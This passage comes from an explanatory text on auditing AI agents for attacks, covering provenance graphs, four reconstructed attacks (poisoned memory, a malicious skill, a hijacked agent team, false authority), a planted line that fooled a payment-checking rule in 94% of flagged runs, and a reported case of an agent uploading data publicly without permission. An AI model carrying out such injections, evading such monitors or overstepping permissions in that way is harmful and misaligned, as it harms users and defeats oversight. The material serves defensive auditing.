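The security information includes where a piece of text came from, whether anyone has tampered with it, what permissions apply and whether the user confirmed an action.

An auditor searches the graph with rules, each of which has four parts:

$$\mathcal{R} = \langle v_{\text{entry}}, \mathcal{P}_{\text{back}}, \mathcal{P}_{\text{fwd}}, \mathcal{C} \rangle$$

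Here is how the rule for tool misuse might work on the theft of the customer list:

1. **Find the entry,** $v_{\text{entry}}$. This is where the problem shows itself, which may be long after the attacker's text arrived. Here it is the use of `send_email` with an unfamiliar address.
2. **Trace back,** $\mathcal{P}_{\text{back}}$. The links lead from the call to the decision, then to the context, and then to the hostile invoice email.
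3. **Trace forward,** $\mathcal{P}_{\text{fwd}}$. The mail server's response shows that the message went out.
4. **Judge,** $\mathcal{C}$. The rule asks whether the arguments were dangerous, whether untrusted text influenced them, and whether the effect went beyond the user's task. If all three are true, the auditor reports tool misuse.

Li and colleagues wrote one rule for each entry in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. They then built a plugin for OpenClaw, running on GPT-5. The plugin constructs the graph from code, settings, logs and extra recording points that capture the full prompt.

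### Four reconstructed attacks

They tested the plugin on four scenarios, which together cover all ten risks:

- **Poisoned memory.** An attacker disguises a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saves it, retrieves it in a later session and deletes the files.
- **A malicious skill.** An add-on that claims to report the weather reads sensitive files, sends their contents out and deletes local data.
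- **A hijacked team.** An attacker alters a message between two of three cooperating agents. The agent that receives it takes on the wrong role and passes the mistake to the third.
- **False authority.** A rogue agent tells another agent to send emails without asking the user. The second agent stores this as a user preference and later acts on it.

In each case, the graph connected the attacker's starting point to the damage. This helps in the poisoned-memory case, for example, because someone reading only the second session's log would see the agent following its own saved rule.

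Li and colleagues reproduced these scenarios from attacks that others had reported, and they knew what each graph should contain. They don't report how many attacks the rules miss or how often the rules flag legitimate work. Several rules also depend on a difficult judgement, such as whether a goal has drifted from the user's request, and the scenarios don't measure how accurately the software makes that judgement.

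The results therefore support using Agent-BOM to investigate known incidents more than to discover new ones. If the company learns that its customer list has leaked, an investigator can trace back from the email that carried it, even if no rule describes the attack. Without that starting point, an attack that matches no rule could go unnoticed in the graph. Li and colleagues acknowledge that missing records or poor rules can make paths incomplete, and they don't claim complete detection.

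### Comparing a trace with the model

A company can also compare ordinary traces with its decision-path model to look for surprises. *AgentLTL* (2026) borrows this idea, called conformance checking, from the study of workflows through event logs. In its example, two runs reach the same correct answer by different steps, a difference that checking only the answers would miss.

An agent can take an unexpected step even when there is no attacker. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent already had the right data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public website without permission, just to get a web address it could cite.

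Suppose the finance company has adopted the address rule from the previous section. In the state "Both", the assistant can write only to a customer's address on file, through a tool called `reply_to_customer`. Later, a developer adds an optional argument, `new_email`, to `query_customers`, so that staff can correct customers' details through the assistant. Nobody updates the threat model. A week later, the log contains this trace:

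| Step | Call | Where the arguments came from | State afterwards | In the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_inbox` | None needed | Untrusted | Yes |
| 2 | `query_customers` for customer 4417 | The email | Both | Yes |
| 3 | `query_customers` for customer 4417, with a `new_email` | The email | Both | No, the model treats this tool as read-only |
| 4 | `reply_to_customer` for customer 4417, with an account statement | The customer's record | Both | Yes |

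Step 4 follows the address rule because the statement goes to the address on file, but the email supplied that address one step earlier. A graph of tool names would show only an inbox check, two lookups and a reply.

The company now has to decide whether to change the threat model or the system. If a developer had added a tool that returned today's date, updating the threat model would be enough, since no defence depends on the assistant not knowing the date. But the address rule works only if strangers can't change the address on file.

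The company should therefore change the system, for example by having the program refuse `new_email` when the context is untrusted, unless the employee has confirmed the new address with the customer by phone. The analyst should then add the move and its check to the model, because staff can still use the move in a trusted context. The company should make this change whether or not the email was genuine, but it should also contact the customer and restore the old address if necessary.

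### Checking where a value came from

Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier from the past transactions. In the attack, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email.

One tested rule flags payments to anyone not found in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every unapproved payment, it reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 in 25 honest runs by GPT-4o, but it also caught fewer successful attacks (70.0% instead of 79.2%).

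An attacker can evade such a rule by planting text that looks like account data. One planted line made 94% of the flagged banking runs look safe. When Kekatos and colleagues changed the rule to accept only values returned by lookups the agent had actually made, the trick stopped working, and the rule caught as many attacks as before.

That fix wouldn't catch step 4 of the finance assistant's trace, because the address does come from a real lookup, in a database the attacker has changed. Kekatos and colleagues also propose trusting a contact only if it existed before the session began, which would catch this trace. They couldn't test the idea because the recorded runs lacked the necessary information.

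### Why the reasoning record is weak evidence

The finance assistant's trace doesn't record the model's reasoning, whereas Agent-BOM gives reasoning its own nodes. An auditor should be cautious with these nodes, because the reasoning is more text that the model has written and may leave out whatever led to a choice. For example, it might mention only the customer's question when the hidden instruction also had an effect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening.

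The text may also be unavailable, since some providers return it encrypted, as Bühler and colleagues note. Even a perfect copy would show only what the model wrote, so when Agent-BOM links a piece of reasoning to a decision, an auditor should treat the link as a possible explanation, not an observed cause.

The auditor can often manage without the model's reasoning. If the address in `new_email` appears in the customer's email and nowhere else in the context, the email is almost certainly its source, even if the model's reasoning gives another source. It is harder to tell why the model made the call at all. The company could repeat that step many times with and without the email and compare how often the model makes the call.

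The most dependable records are of things that the program handles directly:

| Record | What it shows | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which text could have influenced a choice | The full context at each step, with the source of each part |
| Calls | What the agent tried to do, and in what order | The time, the result and whether the program allowed the call |
| Arguments | Who or what each call affected | The exact values, and the lookup or text that contained them |
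| Permissions | What the agent was allowed to do at the time | The account's rights, any approval, and the versions of the model and tool definitions |

Something outside the agent has to keep these records, because an attacker may control what the agent reports. *VIGIL* (2026) uses a separate, trusted collector to record tool calls. AgentSpy records the files, commands and network connections of every program the agent starts. If an agent runs a script that reads private keys and uploads them, the agent's log may show only one command, while AgentSpy also shows which files the script read and where it sent them. In tests, AgentSpy's general security rules detected four of five attack categories and raised no false alarms in 50 runs.

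Approvals need particular care. Kekatos and colleagues found no explicit approval in any of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, because the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks where the agent must ask before changing anything, the user gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. The finance assistant's program should likewise show the employee the exact recipient and message before sending, and store the employee's answer with that call.
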